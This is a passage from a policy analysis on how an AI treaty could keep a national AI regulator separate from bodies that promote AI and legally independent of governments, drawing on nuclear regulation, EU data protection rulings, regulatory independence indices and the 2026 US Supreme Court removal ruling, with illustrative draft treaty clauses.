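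Other congressional texts have a similar problem. A June 2026 text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the Commerce Secretary set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within 60 days, through the department's Under Secretary for Standards and Innovation. The name is weak evidence of intent, but it puts the two aims together. An earlier Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a mandatory evaluation programme inside the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional functions, and its laboratories build some of the world's largest supercomputers.

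A statute also cannot guarantee that officials answer to the department that houses them. In November 2026, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) said that staff at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence were reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the department. A month earlier, the White House had gained its own AI body, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. This is a regulator's work, but the director of national intelligence also oversees agencies that use AI for intelligence.

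In Britain, the technology secretary would be responsible both for AI growth and for the "independent" regulator that ControlAI proposes. The proposal builds on the UK government's promise, in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, to put its AI Security Institute on a statutory footing. The scheme could work if decisions by the regulator's AI Security Board, which would set licensing thresholds, were final, but ControlAI's plan contains no rule against the minister overruling the board.

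The European Union has gone further in combining the regulation and promotion of AI. Its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission's directorate for digital policy. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it included units for AI research and innovation policy alongside those for compliance and safety. EU law requires a member state's nuclear regulator to be functionally separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy, but the AI Act has no such rule for the AI Office.

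One way to compare these arrangements is to find the lowest point at which promotion and regulation answer to the same person or body.

| Arrangement | Home of the regulator | Where the two lines of authority meet |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power, 1954–1974 | Atomic Energy Commission | The commissioners |
| US commercial nuclear power since 1974 | NRC | The President |
| Japanese nuclear power, 2001–2012 | Industry ministry | The industry minister |
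| Japanese nuclear power since 2012 | Commission under the environment ministry | The cabinet |
| Three US AI proposals of 2026 | Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | The Energy Secretary |
| ControlAI's plan for the UK | Technology department | The technology secretary |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | The head of the office |

The regulator and the bodies that promote AI will always answer to the same authority at some level of government, and a treaty cannot change that. A head of government can also pressure a regulator directly, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dealings with the White House since 2025 suggest. But it matters how high that shared authority sits. A minister responsible for both regulation and promotion can settle a conflict between growth and safety alone, in private. If two ministers split those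 responsibilities, one of them has to take the dispute to the cabinet, where other people will hear about it.

### Testing a placement

A reviewer could judge any placement with six questions. A "yes" counts in favour of separation.

1. Is the regulator free of any task to promote, finance, sell or develop AI?
2. Do the lines of authority over the regulator and the promotional bodies meet only at the head of government or the cabinet?
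3. Can the regulator refuse a licence or halt training without the consent of a promotional body or its minister?
4. Can it get tests and technical advice without depending on a promotional body?
5. Can its officials build a career without going back to a promotional body?
6. Does it supervise the state's own models on the same terms as private ones?

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act is a good test case because its division of labour is well documented. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, lists the official's duties, which include setting minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, licensing the verification organisations and reviewing incident reports. None of these duties involves promoting AI, so the bill does well at keeping the regulator's tasks separate from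 promotion.

It gives the Under Secretary too little independent authority. The Commerce Secretary would choose the Under Secretary, who could refuse a licence to a verification organisation. But the most important power, to suspend a developer's training or restrict its model in an emergency, would belong to the Commerce Secretary, whose department has a promotional role. The Under Secretary would only be consulted.

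The arrangements for technical advice are mixed. Private verifiers would assess the developers, and the Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for them. But the office had no hiring authority of its own, so it would probably have had to borrow staff from the rest of the department, which also makes it doubtful that its officials could build separate careers.

The definition of a frontier developer in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) would probably not cover governments that build their own models. It describes an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A military laboratory does not obviously fit that description.

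The July bill therefore gets a clear "yes" on one of the six questions. Trahan has since revised it, and some of the answers may have improved, but the regulator would still be in the Commerce Department. Even so, the July version could arguably have satisfied Article 8(2), because it gave most regulatory functions to a distinct official with no promotional duties. It would therefore be hard to object to that version under a treaty that copied the nuclear wording.

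### Expertise and small states

A reasonable argument for placing the regulator alongside bodies that promote AI is that they have the experts. The Energy Department's laboratories have supercomputers and staff with clearance for weapons secrets. The Commerce Department already enforces export controls on AI chips. A new regulator in, say, the justice ministry would have none of this, and a regulator that cannot understand a model will rely on the developer's account of it.

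A separate regulator can still use this expertise, as long as the promoter supplies evidence and the regulator makes the decision. For example, the regulator could pay a state laboratory to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The danger is a repeat of what happened at the Atomic Energy Commission, where the promotional side controlled the money for safety research. To avoid this, the regulator has to choose the questions, see the full results, and have enough money to repeat an important test elsewhere.

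Nuclear licensing offers one way to deal with lobbying by other parts of government. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the officials who act as judges in contested cases must follow strict rules, much like those for federal judges. Nobody outside the agency may give them relevant information that the other parties cannot see. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to ministries that promote AI. A trade minister could argue that an AI model should go ahead, but only on a record that others can inspect. Some of that record would be secret, and the treaty's reviewers may be the only outsiders who can read that part.

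Staff movement is harder to deal with. AI specialists move between firms, laboratories and government, and a permanent ban on returning to a body that promotes AI would deter many of them from joining the regulator. A waiting period is more realistic, although it gives weaker protection.

Small states also object that they can't staff two bodies, but most don't have to, because a state with no AI industry to promote has little to separate. One or two officials in its justice or environment ministry may be more independent of the promoters than a large agency inside a commerce department. The nuclear convention already works roughly like this. Only about a third of its 95 parties (as of April 2024) operate nuclear power plants. The IAEA lets a party without plants submit a short report, but still asks it to cover Article 8.

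Among small states, separation is difficult for rich ones with very large computing sites. In the United Arab Emirates, public money funds much of the AI industry, and the government is also a keen user of AI. Such a state can afford a separate regulator, but it may have no official who is senior enough to oppose the investors and does not work with them. A regulator shared with other countries might help, but in some monarchies and one-party states the obstacle to independence is the constitution itself.

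The clause should therefore be stricter for host states than for other parties. A host state has the promoters, the money and the risk, so the treaty can reasonably expect it to set up a separate organisation under a different minister. For other parties, separating the functions is enough until they host a large site.

An illustrative second paragraph, on separation, could read:

> 2\. (a) In this Article, "promotional body" means a public body, or a company under a State's control, that:
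>
> (i) trains AI models above the thresholds in the Annex;
>
> (ii) has the task of increasing the development, sale or export of such models or of the computing needed to train them;
>
> (iii) owns a share in, or finances, a developer of such models or a provider of such computing; or
>
> (iv) uses such models in military or intelligence operations.
>
> (b) Each host State shall ensure that its regulator is a separate organisation from every promotional body and has no promotional task.
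>
> (c) No minister or official below the head of government shall have authority over both the regulator and a promotional body. In a regional organisation, no member of the executive acting alone shall have such authority.
>
> (d) The regulator shall not need the consent of a promotional body, or of the minister responsible for one, for any decision under paragraph 1.
>
> (e) The regulator may obtain tests, equipment and advice from a promotional body if the regulator sets the questions, receives the full results and makes the decision alone. It shall record every communication from a promotional body about a pending decision and open that record to reviewers under this Agreement.
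>
> (f) The regulator's powers extend to training by or for the host State. The State may restrict secret information to regulator staff and reviewers who hold a security clearance.
>
> (g) A Party that is not a host State shall keep the regulatory functions of its competent authority separate from any promotional function, and may do so within a single ministry.

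## Writing down what independence requires

A regulator can be fully separate from the bodies that promote AI and still take orders from a minister and have staff who hope to work for the firms they inspect. Most statutes address these pressures by calling the regulator "independent". European data protection law has done the most to make that word a standard courts can test, largely through three cases that the European Commission brought against member states.

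### How "independent" became a set of tests

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required national data protection authorities to act "with complete independence" but did not define the phrase. In Germany, state governments oversaw the authorities that supervised private firms, and could influence or even replace their decisions. Germany argued that this complied with the directive because the authorities only had to be independent of the firms they supervised, and government oversight was just the administration checking itself.

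In *Commission v Germany* (2010), case C-518/07, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data protection authorities must be free from any outside influence, direct or indirect, including the government's. Governments can have their own interests in an authority's decisions. A German state might be a partner in the project under investigation, want the data for tax or police work, or favour a company that matters to the local economy. A government that buys from a frontier AI developer, or regards it as a national champion, could have similar interests.

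The court also held that the "mere risk" of political influence was enough for a breach. Officials who know that a ministry can overrule them may adjust their decisions in advance, which the court called "prior compliance". The Commission therefore did not have to prove that any interference had occurred. This rule makes compliance easier to judge, because pressure on a regulator is rarely documented.

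Austria's Data Protection Commission had better formal protection. Its six members served five-year terms, and the law freed them from instructions of any kind. But the member who ran its daily business was a federal civil servant, whose superior supervised his work and had a say in his promotion. The office staff, on whom the part-time members depended heavily, belonged to the Federal Chancellery, which the commission had to supervise. The Chancellor was also entitled to information about every aspect of the commission's work at any time. In *Commission v Austria* (2012), case C-614/10, the Court of Justice ruled that all three arrangements violated the requirement of independence. It held that a ban on instructions was essential but not sufficient, because the government can also exert influence through careers and staff.

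Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri as data protection supervisor in 2008 for a six-year term. The law allowed his removal only on a few listed grounds, most of which needed a two-thirds vote. Nobody invoked those grounds, but a new constitution replaced his office with a new authority on 1 January 2012 and ended his term almost three years early. The prime minister proposed someone else to head the authority for nine years. Hungary argued that each office had been free from instructions while it existed. The Court of Justice's *Commission v Hungary* (2014), case C-288/12, established that a state may reorganise its regulator but must let the people in charge serve their full terms. Otherwise, the threat of reorganisation would encourage every regulator to comply with the government's wishes in advance.

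The ruling came less than six months before Jóri's term would have ended. The court did not order his reinstatement, although Privacy Laws & Business, in *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*, took the ruling to imply that he should get his job back.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive, contains much of what the court had worked out. Article 52 keeps the phrase "complete independence" and adds tests for it (*Chapter VI*, published by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD). Members of an authority may neither seek nor take instructions from anybody. The authority chooses its own staff, who take direction only from its members. It must also have a separate, public annual budget. The court had noted in the Austrian case that the directive did not require one. Articles 53 and 54 add rules on appointment, dismissal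 and a minimum term of four years.

States have accepted similar wording in a treaty that reaches beyond the EU. Article 15 of Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, requires "complete independence and impartiality" and bans instructions. In the EU, though, a court found the gaps in the Austrian and Hungarian arrangements. An AI treaty is unlikely to have a court with that much power over its members, so its text would need to include from the start what the EU's judges added case by case.

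Human rights law offers a model for such a list. The Paris Principles, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights* (1993), describe what makes a national human rights commission independent:

- a mandate in the constitution or a statute
- members who represent a range of social groups, with government officials taking part only as advisers
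- adequate funding, so that the institution has its own staff and premises
- a fixed term for each member
- freedom to take up any question within its remit, and to obtain the documents it needs
- the right to address the public directly

The principles are not binding, and they do not mention dismissal. They also suit an advisory body better than a licensing one. A human rights commission benefits from having trade unions and campaign groups as members, but an AI regulator that gave seats to interested groups would probably have to give some to developers.

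### The safeguards and how governments evade them

A minister who controls **appointment** can obtain a compliant regulator without giving it an order. The GDPR does little to prevent this, since it lets a government make the appointment alone if the procedure is transparent and the candidate qualified. Guidance that the National Human Rights Commission of Korea publishes on applying the Paris Principles is more specific: selectors should assess applicants against objective criteria made public in advance, and members should serve as individuals, not as delegates of an organisation. A government can still write the criteria to fit one person, or leave the post empty and rely on an acting head whom it can replace at any time. Giving parliament a vote helps less where the governing party controls parliament, but a deadline for filling vacancies works whichever party controls it.

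A **fixed term** stops a new government from installing its own head of the regulator after an election, as long as the term outlasts the electoral cycle, which the GDPR's four-year term often will not. A head who hopes for a second term also has a reason to please whoever grants it, as Hungary pointed out in its defence. The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI), whose committee reviews institutions against the Paris Principles, prefers a limit of one reappointment. GANHRI's *SCA recommendation for German Institute for Human Rights* criticises a German law that sets no limit. A single long term removes the incentive, but the regulator loses experienced people sooner.

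Long terms do little to protect a regulator's members without strict **grounds for removal**. The GDPR allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or when a member no longer meets the conditions for the job. States usually get around such a rule with vague wording. Norway's parliament could dismiss the director of its human rights institution for a breach of contract incompatible with the trust the post required, and GANHRI's *SCA recommendation for Norway* found that this left too much to the discretion of those who had appointed the director. Even a precise ground can be used as a pretext, for instance when a minister discovers an error in an expense claim just before an unwelcome decision. It therefore matters who decides whether the ground exists. GANHRI's *SCA recommendation for the Uganda Human Rights Commission* calls for a ruling by an independent body where appropriate. Some constitutions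 do not permit this much protection, as the US Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the removal of agency heads showed.

A **ban on instructions** keeps ministers from deciding individual licences. It is easy to enact, but a minister can get round it with a phone call. Governments can also use general policy directions to get the result they want. The *RSCAS Regulatory Agencies Report 2009*, based on answers from 175 regulators in 88 countries, found that the typical regulator had five-year terms and protection against dismissal over its decisions, yet politicians could still give it policy instructions and control its budget. Forbidding all policy directions would go too far, because elected governments have a legitimate say in general rules. A treaty can instead require governments to publish their directions and forbid any that concern a single firm or a pending case. Article 52 of the GDPR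 also forbids a regulator's members to *seek* instructions, which prevents a nervous official from passing a hard decision up to the minister.

Austria's case shows why a regulator needs **control of its staff**. AI specialists are scarce, so an AI regulator will be especially tempted to borrow people. Officials on loan from a ministry and engineers on loan from a developer will want to be welcome when they return. Even a regulator with its own employees can lose control of staffing if the ministry has to approve each new post or promotion.

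The **right to publish** makes other kinds of interference riskier for a government, since a regulator that can release its findings can also reveal that a minister ignored them. Governments tend to undermine this right through secrecy rules or by requiring a ministry's press office to clear every statement. Much of what an AI regulator learns will be genuine trade or military secrets, so an unlimited right to publish is unrealistic. A treaty can still require that the regulator, not a ministry, prepare the public version of its findings and be allowed to say when it has left something out.

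**Court review** protects firms from an arbitrary regulator, and it can also protect the regulator if the law allows only courts to overturn its decisions. The GDPR guarantees a judicial remedy against the authorities it creates. Firms can abuse court review to cause delay. If a court suspends an order to halt a training run and takes four months to hear the case, the developer may finish training in the meantime. The halt should therefore stay in force while the court decides, and the court should decide quickly.

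The last safeguard, **limits on moving to and from industry**, is meant to stop officials from favouring a future employer. The GDPR requires national law to set out which jobs members and staff may not take during and after their service, but it sets no minimum waiting period. A former official can often avoid a ban on working for a developer by joining a law firm or consultancy that advises one. Waivers can also weaken a ban. A short waiting period on full pay would deter fewer recruits than a long unpaid one. The law can also ban owning shares in regulated firms.

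### Why a good average is not enough

Political scientists have tried to put such safeguards on a single scale. The best-known index comes from Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, which compares 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries. It has five parts, each worth a fifth of the total:

1. the status of the agency's head
2. the status of its management board
3. its relationship with government and parliament
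4. its finances and organisation
5. its regulatory powers

Every part consists of factual questions, and each answer has a fixed mark between 0 and 1. For example, a five-year term for the head gets 0.6, and a term of more than eight years gets 1. Appointment by one or two ministers gets 0, and appointment by a mix of parliament and government gets 0.75. The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. About a fifth of the cases scored 0 because a ministry regulated directly.

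Suppose that two invented regulators apply for recognition under an AI treaty.

| Part of the index | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Board | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Government and parliament | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Finances and organisation | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Powers | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Agencies A and B both average 0.66, well above most of the regulators in Gilardi's sample. But Agency A depends on a minister for its money. If the questions within each part count equally, a regulator scores about 0.2 for finances and organisation when the government supplies its whole budget, decides whom it hires, and shares control over the budget and internal structure. No minister could easily dismiss Agency A's head, but a minister could stop an investigation by refusing to pay for it. Agency B's head has weaker protection, but no part of its design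 is as open to government control as Agency A's finances.

Averaging implies that a strong safeguard makes up for a weak one. That is doubtful, because a government that wants to influence a regulator needs only one method that works. A treaty should therefore set a minimum for each safeguard.

The minimum should be a concrete requirement, not a score, because a regulator with a perfect score on Gilardi's index would be worryingly unaccountable. It would owe parliament no report, and nobody could dismiss its head for any reason. The index also measures only independence from politicians, so an agency funded entirely by fees from the firms it regulates gets the top mark for its source of income. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, concede that the marks are to some extent arbitrary. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Measuring the formal independence of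 regulatory agencies*, find conceptual and methodological flaws in the existing indices and offer a new measure based on 175 agencies. An earlier version used a statistical model to determine how much each legal provision mattered, and its scores still correlated quite strongly with Gilardi's.

Gilardi's data also suggest that governments will not give an AI regulator much independence unprompted, which is an argument for putting the safeguards in a treaty. Electricity and telecoms regulators scored about 0.32 higher for independence than regulators of food, medicines and the environment, after he allowed for differences between political systems. He argues that investors will not build power stations or networks if they expect politicians to change the rules afterwards, so governments make the regulators independent to attract them. A regulator that can halt training runs protects the public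 but does little to attract investors, so it is closer to the environmental agencies.

### Whether legal protection works in practice

Requiring independence by treaty works only if legal safeguards make the regulator independent in practice, that independence changes its decisions, and those decisions improve outcomes. There is less evidence for each step than for the one before it.

Martino Maggetti scored 16 European regulators of finance, competition and telecoms on formal and actual independence. His measure of actual independence from politicians included how often people moved between the agency and politics, how often the two were in contact, and whether appointments followed party lines. Gilardi and Maggetti report that agencies with a formal score 0.1 higher had an actual score only about 0.04 higher on average, and that formal independence accounted for 5 per cent of the variation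 in actual scores. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms regulator was the reverse. Maggetti concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

His sample is too small to show that legal safeguards have no effect. The estimated slope was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, which is compatible with both no relationship and a one-for-one relationship. All 16 agencies already had some legal protection, so the comparison does not cover regulators that have none.

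A study of Western Europe by Hanretty and Koop is more encouraging. They used data on how agencies' chief executives were appointed as a proxy for actual independence, and found that formal independence was an important determinant of it. The rule of law also mattered, as did the number of "veto players", meaning parties or institutions whose agreement a government needs to change policy. The proxy reflects political control over the top job, but would miss pressure a minister puts on staff while leaving the chief executive in place. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Maggetti also found that regulators tended to be more independent of politicians where there were several veto players, and where the agency was older. A new AI regulator in a country with one dominant party would lack both advantages.

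The strongest research on the outcomes of independence concerns central banks. In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no clear difference in growth or unemployment. In 1992, Alex Cukierman and colleagues compared 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was more closely associated with how often central bank governors were replaced, evidently because governments could replace them without changing the law. These are correlations, and countries that dislike inflation may be more willing to create independent central banks.

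Telecoms is a closer parallel to AI, because governments often owned shares in the firms they regulated. Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied the charges that new telephone companies paid to use the former monopolies' networks in 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003. Charges were higher where the state had a stake in the former monopoly, but less so where the regulator had more legal independence. The literature has little that comes closer to the case of a government that has invested in a frontier developer.

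Both fields have outcomes that are easy to measure, but an AI regulator's main task would be to prevent rare disasters, and a year without one is weak evidence that the regulator is working. Gilardi wrote in 2005 that nobody knew whether independent regulators led to better policy, and five years later he and Maggetti still called the question largely unanswered. They cite Britain's Financial Services Authority as a warning. It was independent in law and in practice, had wide powers and employed more than 2,500 people, but it did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008.

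The safeguards are still worth requiring. They cost less than testing laboratories, outsiders can check whether a statute contains them, and the better evidence suggests that they help where courts and parliaments already restrain the government. They are weakest in states without those restraints, which is where other parties would most like to rely on them.

### The democratic objection

Germany told the Court of Justice that independence of this kind was undemocratic, because officials who can interfere with the rights of citizens and firms should answer to a minister, who answers to parliament. The Court replied that parliament keeps plenty of influence over an independent authority. Parliament can define the authority's powers, appoint its leaders or leave that to the government, and demand regular reports, while the courts make sure that the authority obeys the law.

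*The Independence Illusion*, a commentary from the Society for Computers and Law, disputes this reasoning. It points out that someone has to step in when a regulator behaves badly, and that this will probably be the state. It sides with the court's own Advocate General, who had advised that the Commission should have to show that the German oversight actually hindered the authorities. The objection has some merit, because a rule against mere risk, taken to its limit, would condemn almost any contact between a regulator and a government. The Austrian ruling was more careful on this point, because the judges objected to the Chancellor's unlimited and unconditional right to information rather than to reporting as such.

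The objection is stronger for AI than for data protection. An order to halt a large training run could cost a firm billions and affect national defence, and it would rest partly on a judgement about how much risk a society should accept. Specialists have no special authority on that question. The best answer is for the legislature to decide in public how much risk is acceptable and which models need a licence, within the limits of the treaty, and for the regulator to apply those rules to particular firms. If the legislature dislikes the results, it can change the rules for everyone, but it should not be able to reverse a decision on one developer.

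Giving politicians seats on the regulator's board is a worse solution than letting members of parliament question the regulator at a public hearing, where everyone can see their influence. The German Institute for Human Rights defended the votes of two members of parliament on its board as a source of democratic legitimacy. GANHRI's *SCA recommendation for German Institute for Human Rights* (2022) rejected that defence because an institution has to set its priorities without political interference.

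An illustrative third paragraph, on safeguards, could read:

> 3\. (a) Each host State shall give its regulator, by law, every safeguard in this paragraph. A State may not omit one safeguard because another is strong.
>
> (b) The government shall appoint each leader of the regulator jointly with the legislature or an independent appointments body, after a public call and against published criteria. They shall fill any vacancy within six months, and no acting leader shall serve for longer than that.
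>
> (c) Each leader shall serve a single term of six to eight years. If the State reorganises or replaces the regulator, it shall let the leaders complete their terms in the body that takes over their tasks.
>
> (d) The State may remove a leader only for serious misconduct or lasting incapacity that a court has confirmed.
>
> (e) The regulator and its staff shall neither seek nor take instructions from anyone outside the regulator on a licence, test, inspection, penalty or order. The government may issue general policy directions only if it publishes them and they do not concern a particular developer or pending case.
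>
> (f) The regulator shall choose its own staff. It alone shall direct, assess, promote and discipline them.
>
> (g) The regulator may publish its decisions and findings without approval from any other body. It shall leave out information that the law protects as secret, and may state that it has done so.
>
> (h) Only a court may suspend, change or annul a decision of the regulator. An order to halt training shall remain in force during the review unless the court finds it manifestly unlawful. The court shall hear a challenge to such an order within 14 days.
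>
> (i) During their service, leaders and staff shall not work for, advise or hold a financial interest in a developer or provider of computing that the regulator supervises. For 24 months after leaving, leaders shall not work for or advise such a developer or provider, directly or through another firm. The same restriction applies to senior staff for 12 months after leaving. The State shall pay leaders and senior staff while they are restricted.
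>
> (j) The regulator shall report to the legislature in public at least once a year. The legislature may question the regulator's leaders and change the general rules that the regulator applies, but shall not decide individual cases.

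## States whose constitutions do not allow an independent agency

The third draft paragraph would let a state dismiss its regulator's leaders only for serious misconduct or incapacity that a court has confirmed. The treaty needs both the United States and China, but the United States almost certainly can no longer make that promise, because its Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the President may fire the members of a regulatory commission at will. China could write the promise into a statute, but the statute would not protect the regulator's leaders, because the Communist Party decides who holds senior posts.

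### What the Supreme Court decided

Rebecca Slaughter sat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the five-member agency that enforces American competition and consumer protection law. Members serve seven-year terms, and the statute let the President remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired her and another Democratic member without alleging any of these, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district court found her removal unlawful under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling that had upheld this restriction.

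On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected person, the President. In their view, officials who use that power must answer to the President, and they do so only if the President can dismiss them. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) had treated the FTC's work as closer to legislating and judging than to executing the law. The *Slaughter* majority called three of the FTC's powers executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against firms in its own proceedings, and suing in federal court. Paragraph 1 of the draft article would give an AI regulator similar powers. Germany lost the EU's data protection case, in which it had made much the same argument about accountability.

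On the same day the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), five justices held that courts can review such a removal, that Cook should have received notice and a chance to respond, and that the law protecting governors is constitutional. They let her stay in office during the litigation but did not decide whether Trump had good cause.

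The majority in *Trump v. Cook* based the exception on history, seeing the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had shielded from political control. Justice Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The exception is of little use to a treaty drafter because an AI regulator has no predecessor from the founding era.

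### What lawyers infer for other agencies

*Slaughter* decided only the FTC's position, and the majority said that it was not deciding "the fate of officials not before us". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress "likely" can no longer protect the members of any commission that wields executive power from removal without cause, which would affect dozens of agencies. Other lawyers are less cautious. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) applies the ruling by name to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. In The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), the law professor Jud Mathews treats the NRC's independence as finished. This inference is strong because the NRC makes rules,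 grants licences and imposes penalties.

It is less clear which other safeguards are lost along with removal protection. An article by lawyers in the National Law Review doubts whether Congress can still limit how many commissioners come from one party or set the length of their terms. It also treats removal protection for ordinary civil servants as unsettled, but adds that this may matter little in major cases, because a President can tell a removable agency head to dismiss a subordinate.

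However, the majority in that ruling distinguished the power to enforce the law from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which need not be executive. Congress might therefore still be able to limit the President's power to remove the leaders of a body that only tests AI models and publishes the results, while officials whom the President can remove at will decide on licences. Nobody has tested this idea, and it would be weaker if the body could force developers to hand over their models.

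A treaty cannot restore Congress's power to make an agency independent, because the US Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty does not override the Constitution.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The White House began to take control of the NRC more than a year before *Slaughter*. Until 2025 the commission could issue rules without first sending them to the White House. Executive Order 14215, of 18 February 2025, ended that exemption for all independent regulatory agencies and required their chairs to coordinate priorities with the President's office. It also made the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law binding on agency staff.

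Executive Order 14300 followed in May 2025 and dealt only with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It called for a complete review of the agency's regulations and shorter licensing schedules. According to the text quoted in the NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025), the agency's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and its licensing must consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power.

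Congress had already moved in this direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to adopt a mission statement under which regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. The commissioners approved one in January 2025. A regulator can meet that standard without having to facilitate the technology. But an order like 14300 would give an AI regulator a promotional task, and the regulator would then fail paragraph 2(b) of the draft article even if it remained a separate organisation.

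In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) whose term ran until 2029, without giving a legal cause. The agency's executive director for operations and its general counsel also lost their posts that year, and many experienced staff left. An official from the administration's cost-cutting team reportedly said he expected the NRC to "rubber-stamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already approved. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho 2026) adds that Trump replaced the commission's chair and transferred some of the commission's authority to the Department of Energy. The statute and *Humphrey's Executor* were both still in force when Trump fired Hanson, so legal protection against removal failed in practice a year before the Supreme Court struck it down.

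The NRC's new leadership is rewriting a large part of its rulebook. According to a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the changes involve 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. The letter supports efficient regulation but questions whether the NRC has studied the combined effect of so many changes on safety and independent oversight.

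### What the United States told the other parties

Every party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety must report on how it meets Article 8, so the American report tests whether reporting reveals this kind of change. The NRC completed its tenth national report in August 2025 and published it in May 2026. Section 8.2 states that legislation ensures the agency's "effective independence", and that the President may remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. It does not mention Hanson, whom Trump fired two months before the NRC finished the text.

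The section discloses more about Executive Order 14215. It explains that the order ended the NRC's exemption from White House review and requires the chair to consult the President's office. It also says the agency "is currently evaluating" the order, but that sentence was nine months old on publication, and former officials had by then described White House review as part of the NRC's procedure. The passage on removal became doubtful about a month after publication, when the Court decided *Slaughter*.

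Other parties could send written questions to the United States until 15 December 2025, and answers were due by 16 March 2026. The NRC has usually published its answers as a supplement to the report. On 27 May 2026, its web page *United States of America National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* listed no supplement to the tenth report. Earlier supplements took between seven months and four and a half years to appear, so the absence of this one is not evidence of concealment.

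The findings on the United States are also hard to learn, because the parties' discussions are confidential. The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety presents common issues by theme, without assigning them to countries. Among these issues, independence appears only in a remark that regulators need stable funding to preserve it. The president of the parties' meeting asked delegates to keep the discussion technical and non-political, which made it awkward to raise a head of government's control over a regulator.

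Late reporting is the easiest of these weaknesses for an AI treaty to fix. A state that dismisses its regulator's leader or changes the rules on who may instruct the regulator should tell the other parties within weeks rather than wait for its next periodic report.

### Whether the NRC has lost something important

In February 2026, Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy brought together former NRC commissioners and senior staff. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises their remarks without naming the speakers. One participant said that Hanson's removal had a chilling effect throughout the agency and would make commissioners more cautious about resisting the White House. Others worried that staff would stop expecting their managers to support an unwelcome finding.

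The participants also discussed what would happen if the White House wanted to change a safety rule. Previously, a rule was final once the commission had voted for it. Now the chair might have to negotiate with the White House budget office and then ask the other commissioners to accept the result. Each commissioner has one vote, so the chair could not force a deal on the majority. One participant thought the majority had to make the final decision on safety, but was unsure what would happen in practice. *Slaughter* has weakened the majority's position because the President can now dismiss its members.

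In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Adam Stein argues that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was never wholly independent and that Congress designed it that way. Presidents choose the commissioners and approve the budget, and Congress can overturn the agency's policies. Stein also sees too little control over the agency as a problem. From 2019, commissioners took an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, although internal procedures allowed at most 60, and no President removed anyone for neglect of duty.

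Stein thinks the more important kind of independence is inside the agency. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assess a reactor largely on their own, an expert committee (the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards) reviews the application separately and in public, and the commissioners decide only after both steps. Staff can also file a formal dissent. Stein still considers it critical that no administration, company or member of Congress can push through an unsafe project.

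The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the agency in similar terms. He argued that rising demand for power requires faster licensing (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). He also denied at a House hearing that the agency was under attack (E&E News, *‘Not under attack’*).

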